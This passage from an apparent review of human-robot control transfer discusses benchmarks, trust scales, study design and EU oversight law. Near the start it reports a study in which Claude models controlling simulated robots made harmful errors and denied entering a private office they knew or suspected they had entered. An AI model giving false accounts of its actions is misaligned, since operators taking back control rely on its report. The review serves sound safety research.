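A robot that recognises harmful requests can still do harm by misreading an innocent scene. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave five Claude models the same six everyday scenarios twice, once as text and once with a simulated robot to control. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but they often failed to understand their surroundings when controlling the robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 simulations, although it knew or suspected that it had.

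The researchers chose scenarios that would bring out failures, so these failure rates don't predict how often a robot would fail in a home. But the comparison is good evidence that a model's answers to written questions are a poor predictor of how safely it will control a robot. The denials also matter when a person takes back control, because the operator often has only the robot's own account of what it has been doing.

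### Limits, refusals, requests and stops

A person who hands control to a robot needs it to recognise its limits, decline a task it can't manage, ask for help in time and stop safely. The benchmarks above score very little of this.

| Benchmark | Recognising its limits | Declining a task beyond its ability | Asking for help | Stopping safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid test | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored | Not scored |
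| RoboHarm | Not scored | Not scored; only refusals of harmful tasks count | Not scored | Not scored |
| *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* | Partly, through honesty about past actions | No figure in the main results | No figure in the main results | No figure in the main results |
| HEART-MET | Partly, through unfamiliar data and failure recognition | No separate score | No separate score | No separate score |

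The humanoid test counts only finished tasks as successes, such as getting every piece of laundry into the drum. A robot that reported at the start that it couldn't handle laundry would therefore score no better than one that fumbled until the episode ended. In a separate experiment, Artificial Analysis tested the models with a fragile dish. Laurente-Ticong reports that seven of the nine models broke it at least once, even though they had information that it was fragile. Those breakages don't affect the main score.

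It would be easy to give credit for declining. Suppose a success earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a failure costs $k$ points. A robot with a probability $p$ of success then gains by accepting only if

$$p - (1-p)k > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With $k = 1$, the robot should accept a task when success is more likely than failure. With $k = 9$, where a failure is nine times as bad as a success is good, it should accept only when the chance of success is above 90%. Astra's 61 successes and 39 failures give it 22 points with $k = 1$. If it had declined the ten laundry episodes, it would have scored 32. If it had accepted only the piano, abacus, conveyor and walking tasks, which it completed every time, it would have scored 40, despite completing about a third fewer episodes. Evaluators need to choose $k$ carefully, because a high value favours robots that refuse nearly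 every task, and those robots are no use to someone who wants the job done.

Benchmarks need a similar penalty for requests for help. Otherwise, a robot could improve its score by calling the operator at every step. The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recommends that benchmarks report how much intervention a robot needs and count safe successes separately from unsafe ones. It also points out that stopping can be dangerous, for instance when a humanoid is balancing. A benchmark that scores stopping therefore has to define a safe final state for each task, such as the kettle upright on the table and the hand clear of it.

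Simulators can create situations in which stopping or asking is the right choice. *DualTHOR*, a simulator for two-armed humanoids, includes situations where actions don't go to plan, and current models showed limited robustness in it. This tests how well a model recovers. Letting the model request help, with a penalty for each request, would also test its judgement about when to ask.

### The T0 to T5 scale

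The 2022 NeurIPS workshop *Progress and Challenges in Building Trustworthy Embodied AI* asked how to define standard metrics for trustworthiness. In July 2026, Yang, Chen and colleagues proposed one answer, a scale from T0 to T5. A grade describes how strong a claim the evidence supports about a robot doing specific tasks in a specific setting under a specific supervision arrangement. The same robot can therefore have a high grade in a fenced-off factory cell and a low one in a kitchen.

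| Grade | What the evidence must establish | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing yet; a demonstration may look impressive | Report the set-up, any human assistance and known failures |
| T1 | Repeatable, mostly predefined behaviour within independent limits on speed, force and workspace | Supervise continuously |
| T2 | Selected skills work under monitoring, and the robot stops or enters a controlled state after a recognised fault | Be ready to step in promptly |
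| T3 | A complete task works in validated conditions, and the robot detects when it should slow down, recover or ask for help, while there is still time | Respond when the robot asks |
| T4 | Several tasks work, and the robot handles a defined set of foreseeable failures, even after losing communication or its planner | No immediate response needed for those failures |
| T5 | The claim stays justified as software, tasks and conditions change | Review updates and incidents, and withdraw permissions when evidence lapses |

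The requirements are cumulative. An assessor considers capability, safety, engineering safeguards, the quality of the evidence, and how the operator manages the robot in use. The weakest safety-critical factor limits the grade, so a highly capable general-purpose model without a reliable fallback stays near the bottom of the scale. A score of 61 successes out of 100 wouldn't by itself raise the simulated humanoid above T0, because nobody has established safe limits for it or shown what happens in the other 39 episodes.

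T3 is the important grade for a transfer of control because it requires the robot to notice its own limits and ask early enough, but it is also the grade for which benchmarks provide the least evidence. Yang, Chen and colleagues want the robot to tell the person taking over its state, the hazard it has detected, what the person can do and how much time is left. They also want testers to measure take-over times and outcomes under realistic workloads, and logs to record whether the person took control. A benchmark without human participants can check the robot's message but can't test whether a tired operator understands it.

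The scale's creators call it non-normative, meaning that it describes and compares claims without setting requirements. They chose this approach because acceptable risk depends on the application. A failure rate that is tolerable for a robot sorting parcels may be intolerable for one lifting patients. Each field would therefore have to set its own thresholds, required tests and rules for independent assessment before anyone could formally test a robot for conformity and certify it as T3.

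This is honest, but it limits what the scale can do now. "Early enough" could mean two seconds or two minutes, so two laboratories could give the same robot different grades without either making a mistake. In *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, a survey by a different group, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) judge that the T0 to T5 paper covers governance but only partly explains how to put it into practice. The only survey of physical robots to which they give full marks on that point is their own. For now, the scale is more useful as a list of missing evidence, since someone who wants to claim T3 can see from it that a success rate isn't enough.

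### Simulated operators

A benchmark could simulate the human operator in a transfer of control. Some benchmarks already simulate a partner. *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (2025) describes PARTNR, a benchmark that Meta released in 2024, in which two simulated agents share household tasks. A simulated operator would also watch the robot, answer its requests after a delay, and sometimes answer wrongly or not at all.

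Simulated operators allow tests that are difficult to run with human participants. A tester can repeat a scenario in which the operator falls asleep 10,000 times without endangering anyone, and can give every robot exactly the same operator. Rare combinations, such as a slow reply during a radio failure, become as easy to study as common ones. The tester can also vary one thing at a time, for instance by doubling the delay while keeping the operator's skill fixed, which no instruction to a human participant can do reliably.

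A simulated person behaves the way its designer assumes people behave, and that assumption can be wrong. Fetch Robotics, a maker of warehouse robots, tested its picking robots in a simulation in which workers always walked to the nearest robot. Real workers did not always do this, and the company found that the small mismatch "had a huge impact on the performance of our algorithms", according to Understanding Robots. Running the simulation more times would not have revealed the error, because every run made the same assumption.

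The same thing could easily happen with control transfers. In the blocked-corridor example, a robot that stops waiting after 3 seconds gains nothing if the operator's delays are exponentially distributed with a mean of 15 seconds, but it does gain if the operator is either watching or away, even with the same average delay. A benchmark that assumes exponential delays would therefore show no difference between this robot and one that waits indefinitely. Results can also depend on how the simulated operator updates its beliefs. An operator that learns from the robot's errors by Bayes' rule will adjust about twice as fast as Biswas and colleagues' participants did, so it will stop over-delegating sooner than a person would.

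Simulated operators are more reliable for answering questions about the robot than questions about people. A tester can use them to check whether the robot asks before the time budget runs out, what it does when nobody answers, and whether it releases control when the operator takes over. The simulated operators need to vary for these tests, but they don't need to be lifelike. It would help to run several operators built on different assumptions and check whether the ranking of the robots changes. If it does, the tester needs measured delays and errors from real people before choosing between the robots. Simulated operators can't show whether a person would notice the handover, understand it or want it, because their responses on these points only reflect their designers' assumptions.

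## Reviews of how the studies are designed and reported

Reinmund and colleagues reviewed how researchers have studied variable autonomy. They began with 732 papers, kept 154 after reading titles and abstracts, narrowed those to 67 by publication venue and number of citations, and kept 42, dating from 2010 to 2021, after reading the full texts. This selection favours influential work, and they do not offer their counts as estimates for the whole field.

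### Who takes part, and where

The 42 papers report 28 experiments in which people operated a robot, along with nine numerical simulations, four field tests and one survey. (The review sometimes counts 27 experiments, apparently because its table lists one paper under two designs.) Eleven experiments used students from the researchers' own universities, five used members of the research team, and one recruited at the lead author's institution. It is unclear how the other 11 recruited participants, so none of the experiments clearly included anyone from outside the researchers' institutions. Three experiments had only one participant.

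Research team members are especially unsuitable for testing a handover, because they already know what the robot can do and what each alarm means. Students are better, but a student who drives a rescue robot well may not know what else a firefighter has to attend to at the same time.

Half of the experiments took place in virtual environments. Most of the rest used obstacle courses or arenas built for robot trials, and Reinmund and colleagues list only one realistic outdoor setting and one realistic indoor setting. The lack of realistic settings matters because the usual argument for variable autonomy is that real conditions change unpredictably. Search and rescue was the most common application, with 13 papers, yet few participants can have faced conditions like those in a collapsed building.

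All the participants who controlled a robot were operators, and researchers did not study bystanders or passengers. Reinmund and colleagues found no qualitative evidence of how people experience a robot whose autonomy changes. They acknowledge that their search may have missed some because they looked for papers that describe a technical implementation, but they knew of none elsewhere. Numbers alone can mislead. In the later museum study by Hata and colleagues, a count of one participant's choices could have been mistaken for distrust if she hadn't explained them.

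### One record, several meanings

Researchers often record the same thing and interpret it differently. The table shows some of the interpretations in the 42 papers.

| What researchers recorded | What they took it to measure |
|---|---|
| Number of switches between levels of autonomy | Trust, reliance, or how well person and robot interact |
| Time spent at each level | Trust, reliance, workload, or how well person and robot interact |
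| Amount of information exchanged | Situation awareness or workload |
| Success in the main task | Effectiveness or safety |

An operator who switches modes 15 times in one run could distrust the software, find the interface easy to use, or just like switching. Chiou and colleagues' results look like the last case. The count alone can't distinguish between these explanations, and many papers don't state which quality a measure is supposed to represent.

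Questionnaires could help, but the only established one in common use is the NASA Task Load Index, which measures workload. Three studies asked participants about trust. Only two studies recorded operators' reaction times, the closest measure in the review to take-over time. One of these, by Zieba and co-workers, also recorded how often people accepted a proposed change of autonomy and how long a disturbance took to resolve. These measures are better suited to testing control transfer than most of the measures in the table.

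No study in the review compared switching directly between full manual control and full autonomy with switching through intermediate levels, so the review offers no evidence on whether operators keep better track of a robot whose autonomy changes in smaller steps.

Reinmund and colleagues end with 11 design guidelines, four of which directly concern evaluation. They advise researchers to identify everyone the robot affects, recruit participants who represent those people, plan the study with them, and combine validated questionnaires with interviews or with observation of people in their usual surroundings. A care home study, for example, might include both the resident who started the robot and the night nurse who has to free it when it gets stuck. Researchers should also state what they varied, where the study took place and what each measure is meant to show. This advice is practical.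 Ten Holter and co-workers, for example, consulted insurers, pedestrians and cycling groups when they planned research on accidents with autonomous vehicles.

Validated trust questionnaires will let researchers compare results across studies, but the main scales have no questions about the transfer of control, so researchers will still need to write their own.

### Small stakes and two kinds of error

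*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) covers 65 papers published between 2012 and June 2022, including 46 user studies. Many concern AI without a body, though automated driving is one of the two most common tasks.

Mehrotra and colleagues count 36 of the 46 user studies as including some risk for participants, but in 21 of them participants could lose only points, and in 10 only bonus pay. Taking apart vehicle batteries for recycling was the one task that was risky in itself, though this classification is uncertain because the review elsewhere lists the same study among those with little or no risk. The remaining ten of the 46 studies either relied on participants to treat an imaginary danger as real or did not discuss risk.

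Mehrotra and colleagues doubt that people demonstrate trust at all when misplaced trust has no consequences. This is a strong objection to measuring willingness to hand over control in a study where nothing is at stake. It matters less for a test of whether people notice a mode change, since someone who misses an alarm in such a study may well miss it in an emergency too.

A third of the user studies measured trust only once, so they couldn't show how trust changed with experience. About two-thirds recruited people without expertise in the task. The driving studies recruited licensed drivers, but only three of the other studies recruited experts.

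The most common score for behaviour adds the number of times a person accepts correct advice to the number of times they reject wrong advice. This total can hide the kind of error a person makes. Suppose a robot offers to take control 100 times and can manage the situation in 80 of them. A person who accepts every offer scores 80, as does a person who rejects all 20 offers the robot can't manage and 20 that it can. The first person trusts the robot too much and the second too little.

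| | Accepts good offers | Declines bad offers | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator who always hands over | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% |
| Operator who is cautious | 60 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% |

The operator who always hands over control has over-delegated 20 times, and the cautious one has under-delegated 20 times. If a bad handover injures someone while an unnecessary refusal wastes a minute, the first operator's errors are much worse, so testers should report the two kinds of error separately. Mehrotra and colleagues also found that 45% of the papers with user studies focused on detecting excessive trust, and that researchers often overlook insufficient trust.

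No paper in the review explained how to score appropriate trust when a decision isn't a choice between two options. This is a serious gap for shared control, in which a person continuously adjusts how far to follow the robot's steering. It is less of a problem for a handover, which the person can accept or decline.

Alternatively, testers could calculate the best pattern of delegation beforehand and measure how far people depart from it. For a robot, they could use the expected-utility formula if they know how well the robot performs in each condition. That performance may change during the test, for instance when rain degrades a car's sensors, and only five of the reviewed papers mentioned this difficulty.

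### What to explain, and to whom

A perfect score for delegation wouldn't show that people understood what they were doing. In *Who's in charge here?*, Methnani and colleagues suggest that designers break transparency down by asking what the human-robot team's mission is, who the stakeholder is, what that person needs to know, why they need to know it, and how the system can provide it.

The answers differ greatly between stakeholders. A hypothetical example is an inspection robot that surveys a damaged building and has just switched from joypad control to autonomy.

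| Stakeholder | What they need to know | Why | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | That the software is driving, and where it will stop | To decide when to pick up the joypad | A spoken alert and a planned path on the map |
| Rescue worker nearby | Which way the robot is about to move | To stay clear of it | A light or sound on the robot |
| Accident investigator | Who had control at each moment, and why it changed | To establish responsibility | A time-stamped log |

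An experiment that tests only the operator's alert covers only one row of this table. A rescue worker who can't tell whether a person is steering the robot may step in front of it, expecting a driver to see them.

In *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction*, Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues describe a way to test how well people understand a robot without asking them to rate their own understanding. Participants first watch or use the robot. The researcher then presents a new situation, asks what the robot will do, and compares the answers of participants who received explanations with those of participants who did not. In a harder version, the researcher gives participants the situation and the robot's action, and asks what would have to change for the robot to act differently.

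Both versions suit a handover. Before releasing control, an operator could look at a picture of a half-open door and predict whether the robot will drive through, stop or ask for help. The tester would then run the robot to check the prediction. An operator who predicts wrongly has not understood what they are handing over, even if they found the explanation clear.

An explanation can also be clear and convincing but misreport why the software acted. Wachowiak and colleagues point out that neither users' ratings nor the team's performance can reveal this. Dasgupta and co-workers offer a partial check based on consistency. A system that gives the same explanation twice should have made the same decision both times. If the inspection robot says it stopped because of rubble, the tester can check whether it stops whenever it reports similar rubble. A robot that passes may still be wrong about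 the rubble, so the tester also needs to inspect the corridor.

### Planning studies that others can repeat

HRI researchers have been trying for some years to agree on better practice. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has organised a series of workshops to encourage common test methods, benchmarks and shared datasets. Bagchi, Aksu and colleagues (2020) write in *Test Methods and Metrics for Effective HRI in Collaborative Human-Robot Teams*, a report on the 2019 workshop, that the field has few consistent ways to measure how effective an interaction is. After five workshops, NIST began a new series in 2025 that also covers physical test objects (Zimmerman, Virts and colleagues, 2025, *The Road to Reliable Robots*).

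The roboticist Laurel Riek, who gave the 2019 keynote, thought the field spent too much effort evaluating finished systems and too little finding out what the problems were. In a project on robots for people with dementia, her group collected ideas from their caregivers, whereas earlier studies had asked only patients and doctors. This led to an unexpected goal, having the robot take on some of the emotional burden of care. Researchers who test control transfer could likewise start by asking operators, who may want to know something at a handover that no researcher has thought to measure.

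Riek also advised researchers to choose measures that are useful to later work rather than merely convenient, and to borrow measures from fields such as psychology before inventing their own. She warned that hypothesis tests tailored to one laboratory's conditions produce results that are hard to reproduce.

Other speakers at the workshop recommended representative participants, a large enough sample, and allowance for the novelty of meeting a robot. What counts as large enough depends on how much people vary. For an experiment with two equal groups, a standard approximation is

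$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of people per group, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation within each group, and $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

Chiou and colleagues' training experiment had ten people per group. If both groups varied as much as the operator-only group (a standard deviation of 23.8 seconds on the first run and 6.1 on the fifth), the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 30 seconds on the first run and about 8 on the fifth. The lack of a significant difference on the fifth run is therefore decent evidence against a large advantage for either system, but the experiment could easily have missed a 5-second advantage.

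Pilot tests help researchers make design choices that they can't calculate in advance. *Lessons Learned About Designing and Conducting Studies From HRI Experts* (2022) came out of a workshop where experienced researchers advised on 16 planned projects. It recommends pilot tests especially for setting task difficulty. Participants have no reason to take control back from a robot that copes with everything, and they won't hand control to one that constantly fails.

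Studies with a hidden human operator need extra detail in their reports, and Riek published guidelines for them in 2012. When a study involves a transfer of control, readers need to know what the operator could see, which functions the operator controlled, and what rules the operator followed when the robot appeared to ask for help. They also need to know how long the operator took to respond, because they could mistake, for example, a two-second delay each time the participant hands over control for a property of the robot.

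Most experiments also pair one person with one robot. At the 2019 workshop, Malte Jung of Cornell University described a study in which a robot arm handed blocks to two people building a tower and favoured one of them. A similar set-up could test whether two people each assume the other is watching the robot, a failure that single-operator experiments can't produce.

### A form for reporting studies

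Other laboratories can make only limited use of a well-designed study if the published paper leaves out the details. Spitale and co-workers looked at 18 conferences that each published at least seven HRI papers in 2022, and found that only two had guidelines for transparency and reproducibility. *Improved Replicability of Human Studies in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that participants in the NIST workshops formed a study group in 2020 under IEEE, an engineering association that publishes standards. A later IEEE working group drafted a reporting appendix for conference papers.

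Holthaus, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Would Human-Robot Interaction Conferences Benefit From More Formal Reporting?*, turned that draft into an 11-page web form. Researchers enter the number of participants and why they chose it, how they recruited participants, what expertise the participants had, what the experiment varied, and their hypotheses. They also describe the instructions, the timing and any deception, and say where to find the code and data.

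To evaluate the form, Holthaus and colleagues listed 42 papers that had won or competed for best-paper awards at two HRI conferences, and invited one author of each. Nine took part, trying the form and then answering a questionnaire. Eight agreed that the form was clear, and six that its format made it easy to fill in. Seven agreed that making it mandatory would benefit reviewers, seven that it would benefit the field, and six that it would benefit authors.

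Some experts worried about the extra work, and some found the form too focused on quantitative studies. They split evenly on whether it needed more detail. One expert recommended strongly encouraging its use instead of requiring it, because a requirement might discourage submissions.

This evidence is encouraging but slight. People who agree to spend time on a reporting form probably care about reporting already, and an experimenter stayed in the online meeting while each expert answered the questionnaire, which may have discouraged criticism. All nine were experienced, so the results don't show whether a beginner could use the form. Holthaus and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether the form makes studies easier to reproduce. Researchers could test this by giving some laboratories only the paper and others the paper with the completed form, then comparing how closely they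 recreate the procedure.

The form lists no fields specific to control transfer, such as who could switch modes or how many requests went unanswered. Holthaus and colleagues suggest adding sections that appear only for certain kinds of study, and these questions would fit well in one.

The form and the wider guidance it belongs to are both unfinished. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Design of Human Subjects Studies in Human-Robot Interaction*, known as P3108, is meant to cover the choice of participants, existing questionnaires and the reporting of results. In *Call for Reviewers* (May 2026), Bagchi asked researchers to check a draft of 65 to 70 pages, which the group planned to submit to IEEE that year. A separate team had already begun recruiting experts to refine its own checklist, according to ISPR's *Delphi study about expert consensus on reporting human-robot interaction user studies*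 (2024). Having two competing checklists would make it harder to standardize how studies are reported.

### The risk of fixing methods too early

Driving research is the best argument for uniform methods, because similar procedures allowed Zhang and colleagues to combine results from many laboratories. Nobody could combine results for variable-autonomy robots in this way, because the tasks, measures and even the meanings of the measures differ. Wachowiak and colleagues likewise note that the variety of trust scales makes studies harder to compare.

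They also observe that existing scales often fit a new experiment badly, which is an argument against choosing one now. Some early choices have stayed in use too long. For example, the SAE standard for cars still uses a single scale of autonomy levels, despite researchers' objections.

Rosenfeld proposed a score that penalises an explanation for each additional rule it uses, reasonably assuming that simpler explanations are easier to understand. Zemla and co-workers, however, found that people prefer complex explanations that mention several causes. Wachowiak and colleagues conclude that the right complexity depends on context. If a standard had adopted Rosenfeld's score, designers would have had to shorten explanations even where users wanted more.

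Researchers also disagree about experiments themselves. Hoffman and Zhao published a primer on running them in HRI, and Seibt and co-workers replied that human social interaction is complex enough to require a mixture of methods. A standard based only on controlled experiments would suit the inspection robot quite well, since its operator has a defined task and a clear score. It would suit a care robot much less, because a resident may gradually stop using the robot for reasons no single session would reveal.

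Standardizing what researchers report seems much safer than standardizing how they score it. Published averages cannot be rescored, but if every laboratory published a time-stamped log of each request, control movement and mode change, researchers could use the same data whether they count a take-over from the first touch or from the first steering movement. They could also recalculate old results when better measures are developed.

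However, a log doesn't record who an operator thought was in control at the moment of a collision, and if nobody asked at the time, no one can find out ten years later. Researchers therefore have good reason to agree early on a few short questions about each transfer of control, even if the wording is imperfect, and to add any others their own robot requires.

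## Standards and legal requirements that bear on control transfer

Some existing standards and laws set requirements that affect control transfer. Most require the machine to have a stop button, a mode selector or a log, but few address the person who has to notice that the mode has changed and reach the button in time.

### What ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers

ISO/IEC TS 8200, the specification on controllability, comes closest to a standard for transfers because it defines engagement and disengagement precisely. It is guidance, so nobody has to follow it. The full 34-page text costs 159 Swiss francs. The free preview ends early in the sixth of nine clauses, and only the titles of the later parts are public.

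In the preview, ISO/IEC recommend that a transfer stay within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity, and that it interrupt both the system and the controller as little as possible. Control uses resources and affects the surroundings. For the inspection robot, a transfer might take ten seconds of the operator's attention, use some battery charge and block a corridor. The software may also have lost its position on the map while the operator is unsure which mode is active. Designers should try to remove or reduce both kinds of uncertainty.

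Some of the recommendations about system states are specific enough to test. Each state should last long enough for people to test it and act on it, qualified people should be able to observe it, and the system should enter it through defined operations. The software on Chiou and colleagues' real robot could take control back after a couple of seconds, so the robot arguably fails the recommendation on duration.

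ISO/IEC also suggest that a system that fails to reach its intended state can return to its original state and try again. This works for a robot standing in a corridor, but not for a car whose driver has already let go of the wheel and looked away. The specification also defines an atomic operation, one that is guaranteed either to happen or not to happen, which may help here. If a handover were atomic, the driver would keep control until the software had confirmed that it was driving, so one of them would always be in control.

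The contents list includes parts on uncertainty during a transfer, estimating the cost of a transfer, controllability levels and systems that keep learning. The last clause covers verification, with functional and non-functional testing, and validation, including retrospective validation. In ordinary engineering usage, a functional test of the inspection robot would check whether the joypad button returns control, and a non-functional test would check how quickly it does so and how often it fails on a busy network. Retrospective validation usually means judging a system from records of its past use.

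The preview contains no thresholds or test scenarios for a control transfer. Judging by the page numbers, the remaining clauses probably don't contain many either. The parts on uncertainty and on controllability levels take up at most about a page each, and testing and validation together take up four. Those pages have to cover every kind of automated AI system, from credit scoring to vehicles. A laboratory that follows the specification will probably still have to choose its own tasks, deadlines and participants.

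### Graded transparency in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001-2021, a standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, sets levels that an assessor can check. The levels below come from a shortened version for robots in *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which described the draft before IEEE approved the final text. A formal assessment would have to use the published wording.

The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of what the system did, and in a form the stakeholder can understand. The draft has a separate scale from 0 to 5 for each of five stakeholder groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses.

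| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and actuator outputs |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | The same log in a standard format, with the robot's high-level decisions |
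| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if...?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative, but the users' levels are not, so a designer can provide the simulation without the manual.

Suppose the inspection robot's software takes over from an operator who has slowed down to read a hazard sign. At level 2 for investigators, the log would show joypad commands that no longer move the wheels. Level 3 would add the decision to switch to autonomy, and level 4 would add the reason, that the robot had made too little progress. With that entry and the video, an investigator could work out that the software had mistaken slowing down to read for a failure. But no level requires a record of what the operator saw or who the operator thought was driving.

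Level 4 for users suits the decision to hand over control, because an operator could ask beforehand what the robot would do if it met a half-open door. Answering such questions was beyond the state of the art in robotics in 2021. A general-purpose language model can now produce a fluent answer, so having this function proves much less than it once did. The models that Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested often gave false accounts of where the robot had been.

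The draft's definition excludes false information, but for each level an assessor only has to determine whether the required property is demonstrably present. To check that the robot's answers are honest, the assessor would also have to run the robot and compare some of those answers with its behaviour. Winfield and colleagues also acknowledge that explanations can make people overconfident.

A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a good manual alone could be enough for a robot to comply. Winfield and colleagues consider a bare claim of compliance misleading and want designers to state a level for each group, guided by an ethical risk assessment. In one of their examples, a company planning a hospital cleaning robot chooses level 3 for investigators and leaves out the reasons for decisions, because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. Those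 would be weak reasons for leaving them out of a robot that takes control from people.

For bystanders, the lowest level requires a robot to identify itself as an autonomous system at the start of any interaction. If the robot changes mode, bystanders also need to know whether a person is steering it at that moment, so this requirement is not enough. The hospital cleaner's lights and sounds would be more useful because they indicate what it is doing at any time.

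### Human oversight under Article 14

ISO/IEC describe controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight, and EU law will require oversight for some AI systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which designers must build so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The measures have to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

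- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware that people tend to rely too readily on automated output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

The article covers the decision to use a robot, the period of robot control and the return of control. It has no specific rule for the release of control and sets no response time. In the earlier example, the operator needs eight seconds to respond to an alarm but gets only two. It would be hard to call this oversight effective, even with a working stop button, but it violates no numerical limit in the article.

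Article 9 of the Act partly fills this gap. Providers must test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds that they have defined beforehand to suit the system's purpose. A manufacturer could set a take-over time for the 99th percentile of operators or test only whether the button works, and the Act doesn't settle which is appropriate.

The requirement on over-reliance is also weaker than it looks, because being aware of a tendency doesn't prevent it. Participants in a study by Salem and co-workers noticed that a robot was erratic but were still about as willing to obey it. Passing a quiz on automation bias would therefore be poor evidence that a supervisor will intervene.

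### When the oversight rules will apply

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to AI with listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment, and a year later to AI in regulated products. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. Negotiators agreed on a draft on 6 May 2026, and Ahmadi and Haas (2026), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, expected significant changes, particularly for machines and robots. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline, and moved the dates to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

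The same regulation changed how the law will treat robots by moving machinery to the group of products to which most of the AI Act, including Article 14, does not apply directly. Road vehicles were already in that group. Lawmakers moved machinery because it has its own EU regulation, and they wanted to avoid applying two overlapping sets of rules to the same machine. Robots that count as medical devices stay under the Act.

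The Commission must now add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The commentary *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* concludes that the protection has moved rather than disappeared. That seems right for the manufacturer's duties, since the Commission has to reflect Article 14 of the AI Act and the Act's rules on logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

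Article 26 of the AI Act requires users of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Commission does not have to carry this article over into the rules for machinery, so for robots sold as machinery the duty will have to come from elsewhere, such as workplace safety law. Article 26 also doesn't explicitly require the overseer to be available when control is transferred, which Methnani and colleagues consider essential.

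These requirements will apply to a robot only if the AI is a safety component of the product, or the product itself, and the product falls into a class that the law requires an outside body to assess. In 2026, the European Union narrowed the meaning of "safety component", so software meant solely for convenience or automation no longer counts as having a safety function. But a component still qualifies if its failure endangers people, so navigation software that could drive a warehouse robot into a worker should remain covered even if it is marketed as an automation feature.

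If a manufacturer sells the first unit of a medical robot before August 2028, it can keep selling that model under the earlier rules until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Robot software changes often, so how long a model can stay under the earlier rules depends largely on which updates count as significant. A new navigation model, for example, could greatly change when the robot asks for help, even if no visible part changes.

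### The missing European standards

Manufacturers usually follow a harmonised standard to show that they meet a broad legal requirement. Once the EU publishes a reference to the standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a product meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act, including standards on human oversight.

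Those standards are late, and the European Union gave the delay as one of its reasons for moving the dates. Many of the technical standards, guidelines and assessment procedures were still in development when the change took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

The standard on human oversight will matter for robots even though the main part of the AI Act no longer covers machinery. Until the Machinery Regulation has its own AI standards, a robot that meets the AI Act's standards will benefit from the same presumption of conformity. Depending on what it requires, the oversight standard could let robot makers rely on an accessible stop button alone or give them a reason to run tests with representative operators.

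The 2026 regulation also makes such tests easier to arrange. EU countries may now let manufacturers test high-risk AI in machinery and vehicles under real conditions, to check whether it meets the Act's requirements, including the one on oversight. The country must first set up a framework that gives the people involved a high level of protection, and notify the Commission. A manufacturer could then measure whether supervisors notice a request for help on an actual building site, rather than in a laboratory simulation.

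### Changing modes on industrial and service robots

Industrial robots have had rules on mode changes for decades, mainly because the mode determines whether a person can safely stand next to the arm. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for these robots, has a 2025 edition. In automatic operation, safeguards such as fences and sensors protect people from the arm. In manual operation at reduced speed, a person near the arm must hold an enabling device to move it, and the arm can move no faster than 250 millimetres per second. Letting go of the device stops the robot.

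The enabling device avoids several problems with take-over requests. If a worker faints or panics and lets go, the robot stops, and the worker does not have to notice an alarm or understand what went wrong. This works because a stationary arm is usually safe.

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, requires a machine to have a mode selector that locks in each position if its modes need different protective measures or working procedures. Each position must correspond to a single mode, and the selected mode must override all others except the emergency stop. This protects a technician inside a robot cell from someone outside who restarts automatic operation. The rule would be difficult to reconcile with mixed-initiative software that changes modes by itself, unless all of the robot's modes are safe under the same protective measures.

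For mobile machines with an autonomous mode, the regulation also requires a supervisory function that informs a remote supervisor about the machine, warns of dangers that need intervention, and lets the supervisor stop or restart the machine or move it to a safe position. This covers much of what an operator needs to take back control, but the regulation doesn't specify how many seconds of warning the supervisor should get or how many machines one supervisor can look after.

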